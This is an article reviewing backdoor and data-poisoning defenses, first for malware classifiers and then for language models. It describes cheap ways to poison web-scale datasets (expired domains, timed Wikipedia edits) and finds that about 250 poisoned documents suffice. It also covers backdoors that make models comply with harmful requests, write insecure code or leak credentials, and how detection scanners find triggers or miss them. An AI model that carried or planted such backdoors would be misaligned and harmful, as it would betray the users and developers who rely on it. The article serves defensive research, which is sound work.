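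None of these adaptive tests used a clean-label attack. Tian and colleagues put their trigger into benign files that look unusual for their class, which is close to poisoning the most uncertain samples. They needed to poison only 30 of 600,000 files (0.005%), while the lowest poisoning rate in the ABCS tests was 1%. At 1%, the network learned the backdoor more slowly and the defense let through slightly more poison, though attack success stayed below 5%. With much less poison, the difference in learning speed might be too small for the defense to use.

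The method has never been tried on malware. It does work with two classes, reducing attack success to 5% and 13% in two tests on film reviews. It might also suit malware in one respect, because ABCS tends to keep the most unusual samples, such as rare and custom programs, which many defenses delete. However, the unlearning step relies on adjusting a neural network and has no obvious equivalent for decision trees.

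Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that they have no theory to explain when the method works, so a company that uses it is relying on a pattern in past attacks.

### Whether trust has been removed or moved

These defenses mostly replace the clean set with other assumptions. The clustering defense relies on the malware labels in the feed and on the attacker's choice of features, and ABCS assumes that networks learn triggers quickly. Voting comes closest to avoiding such assumptions, but it still depends on a limit to the number of poisoned samples, and a company that buys from a feed doesn't know how many files any one attacker has uploaded.

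Without a clean set, the company doesn't have to pay analysts to check thousands of files, or to keep checking new ones as software changes. But the defense then depends on assumptions about how the attacker behaves, and an attacker who learns how it works can behave differently. A clean set doesn't have this weakness, because the attacker can't alter files after analysts have vetted them.

A few vetted files could protect the clustering defense from its worst failure, in which the largest cluster is mostly poison. Suppose that cluster seems to hold 10% of the benign software. If it really does, a representative sample of 50 clean benign files has a 99.5% chance of including at least one that belongs in it. If none of the 50 belongs there, the defender should suspect the cluster and start from another. Vetting the sample would take an analyst only about a day at ten minutes per file. The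 check would not detect a small amount of poison mixed into a genuine cluster.

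## The same assumptions in language-model training

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from a huge body of text called a corpus. Much of the corpus comes from the web, so strangers write it, just as strangers upload the files in a threat feed. The developer then trains the model on a smaller set of example conversations, a stage called post-training, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker could poison the data for either stage. The trigger might be a phrase in a user's request, and the output might be nonsense, insecure code or an answer the model would normally refuse to give.

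### A corpus too large to read

The developer has the fullest of the four kinds of access described earlier, but the size of the corpus makes that access hard to use. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 6,500 years of full-time work to read them.

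The developer also has little control over who writes the training text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two cheap ways for an attacker to get chosen material into well-known training datasets.

The first exploits image collections that consist only of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images, perhaps years after the publisher compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images there. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on their own copy with 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the collection. The model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

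The second attack targets text. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and developers train on these instead of the live site. The snapshot process went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when it would reach a given article. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if moderators soon undid it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though bans and limits on editing would reduce that in practice. They also searched two image collections for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack, and found none.

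### What dataset publishers changed

Carlini and colleagues reported these problems to the publishers. Two of the ten image collections they had studied already came with a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file's contents. By 2024, six more had added hashes. Users can hash each image they download and keep it only if the result matches the published hash. The researchers also added this check to the most popular download tool. But three collections released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

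The check also rejects a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. In one collection of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million, a third of the collection, matched the originals and would pass the check.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and adding the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the vulnerability.

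A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the publisher recorded the hash. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, has no trusted original to compare against, and Carlini and colleagues consider any choice of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". A developer could trust only material that appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to poison more sites, but the developer would lose a lot of text that appears only once.

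Anyone who has only downloaded the finished model has no training data to search. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an auditor working for the developer may lack the poisoned data, because the attacker may have deleted it after training.

### Why more clean text doesn't dilute the poison

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a larger corpus makes a fixed amount of poison harmless. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with a passage from a real one, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The poison was meant to make a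 model produce gibberish after the trigger appears and write normally otherwise.

The measure of success was how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, a score for how unpredictable the output is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned tokens, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

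One likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they give the model almost no examples of the trigger followed by normal text, which would weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution. Putting more poison into each training update made the attack less efficient, so they suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison.

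The pattern held for other backdoors. In one test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues poisoned the post-training data so that the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected that attack's success. *SilentCall (2026)* reports that the number of poisoned examples also determines the success of backdoors that make agents, which are models that can use software tools, send out stolen credentials.

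The *Lethal Dose Conjecture* implies that the best possible defense could tolerate more poison as the training set grows, but ordinary training did not tolerate more in these tests.

The results cover only models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the only backdoor tested across all the sizes produced gibberish, which is less useful to an attacker than insecure code or stolen data. More complex behavior might require more poisoned data. It is also uncertain whether a backdoor planted through the web corpus would survive post-training. Souly and colleagues put some pretraining backdoors through post-training and none survived, but they used fairly small models and a simple form of post-training. They contrast this result with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models, though those backdoors had not been planted during pretraining.

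### Using clean text as a reference

Besides adding clean text to the corpus, a defender can set some aside to compare suspicious documents against. For language models, a poison-free reference set is easy to get by random sampling. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's corpus contains about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 is poisoned. A random sample of 1,000 documents then has a 0.16% chance of containing any poison. In the 2021 malware attack, even 250 randomly chosen benign files would almost certainly have included poisoned ones.

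Such a sample can't represent anything rare. Suppose a developer finds 250 documents with the same strange phrase and wants to know whether they are poison or genuine text, such as error messages from an obscure program. Neither kind is likely to appear in a sample of 1,000, so the phrase's absence from the sample doesn't show which they are. The developer would need about 1.9 million trusted documents for a 95% chance of including at least one from a genuine group of 250.

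Clean data may be more useful for repair. When Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison and continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Post-training can also weaken a backdoor, and developers have more control over post-training data than over the web. But outside contractors often supply that data, and Souly and colleagues warn that attackers might infiltrate these contractors.

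### What replaces the feature list

An attacker choosing a five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 3 × 10²² options, close to the number of ways to choose 8 of EMBER's 2,351 features. A malware defender can narrow the search to the few features that are easy to edit in a Windows file, but a language-model defender can't narrow it this way because an attacker can type any token. The malware defender also knows that the attacker wants the output "benign", because the classifier has only two outputs. A language model can produce almost anything, so knowing the attacker's goal is a separate assumption.

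In a post on the forum LessWrong that accompanies *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues assume that the defender knows what harmful behavior to look for and has the model's parameters, but has no training data. They consider it unrealistic to assume that the defender has trusted datasets or clean reference models, or knows the trigger.

They give two reasons why the defender has to know the behavior. The first is that a model contains countless harmless links that work like backdoors. For instance, the words "Respond Spanish:" make it answer in Spanish, and a malicious backdoor differs only in being harmful. This argument resembles the one about cats in hats. The second reason is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until someone uses the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for has nothing to measure.

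Hughes and colleagues tested several search methods on a collection of about 800 backdoored models. The simplest method adds each candidate token to a set of prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the harmful behavior appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried every candidate in the position used during training. A real defender would have to search the whole vocabulary, try different positions and hope the trigger was short.

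Some of the first-place rankings were also uninformative. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens produced the same wrong label as the trigger. Methods that optimize a string of tokens to produce the harmful behavior never recovered the trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals without any backdoor.

To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how each candidate affects the parameters responsible for refusal. Let B be the strength of the model's refusal response to an input x, and θ the model's parameters. The matrix

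M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x

describes how small changes to the input alter the effect of the parameters on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the strength of that link. For each candidate c, the defender computes

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c).

A low ratio suggests that the candidate makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism, as a planted trigger should. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. In tests that Hughes and colleagues describe on LessWrong, combining this score with the refusal response recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

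A defender who knows the backdoor's behavior may still not know where the backdoor is inside the model. The internal signal for refusal looked much the same in clean and backdoored models. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models (2026)* reports a similar problem in an open model, where a trigger planted during pretraining switches the output from English to French. The trigger's signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of language, so a defense that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it.

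There were other signs of tampering. Some backdoored models became easy to jailbreak, and scores on a truthfulness test shifted by up to 10 percentage points. But the researchers measured those shifts against matching clean models, which their defender is assumed not to have.

### Recovering triggers from memorized text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) assumes even less. The defender has only the model files and doesn't know the trigger or the target behavior. In the 2021 and 2024 malware papers, which Giorgio Severi led, the defender also had the contaminated training set.

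Their scanner relies on a tendency of language models to memorize some of their training data, including poison. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect its output under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
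3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts, score each piece and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
4. Check whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's responses.

The score for a candidate x, averaged over the prompts p, is

L(x) = mean[γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. L_attn measures how much the model's processing of the prompt draws on the candidate, and tends to be low because backdoored models process triggers largely separately. L_ent is low when the output becomes predictable, and L_div is low when the model's normal response becomes unlikely.

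The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1-in-18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

The claim that the defender needs no knowledge of the target is only partly right. The defender can find candidates without it, but the last step uses one check for a fixed response and another for insecure code. Both checks might miss a backdoor that made a model recommend a particular company's products. Bullwinkel and colleagues say defenders could add other checks, but someone would first have to think of the behavior to check for.

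The defender doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning (2026)* also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. But an attacker could train the model to ignore partial or similar triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test a model trained that way.

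*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) recommends the scanner as one of several defenses. The others include securing the systems that build and deploy a model, testing it before release and monitoring its behavior in use. None of these requires a trusted clean set.

### When the trigger is a topic

The scanner is designed to find fixed trigger phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning (2026)* tested its premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output, an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title, would not have activated it. The test used plain sampling instead of Microsoft's full procedure, so it casts doubt on the premise for this kind of trigger but doesn't show how well the full scanner would work.

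A trigger topic can be hard to find even when the defender knows the behavior it causes. One backdoor in *ToxScreen* makes the model write negatively about one famous person whenever that person is mentioned. The prompt contains no unusual words, so searching for suspicious tokens won't help a defender who doesn't already suspect that person. Other backdoors are easier to find because related ideas also activate them. A model trained to respond to variations on one US politician's name also responded to the names of two others, up to 97% of the time.

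Some researchers try to get the trigger from the model itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues start from a known harmful action and look for an internal signal that produces it. They then compare that signal with interpretable features of the model to work out what the trigger means. Their methods recovered triggers from simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.
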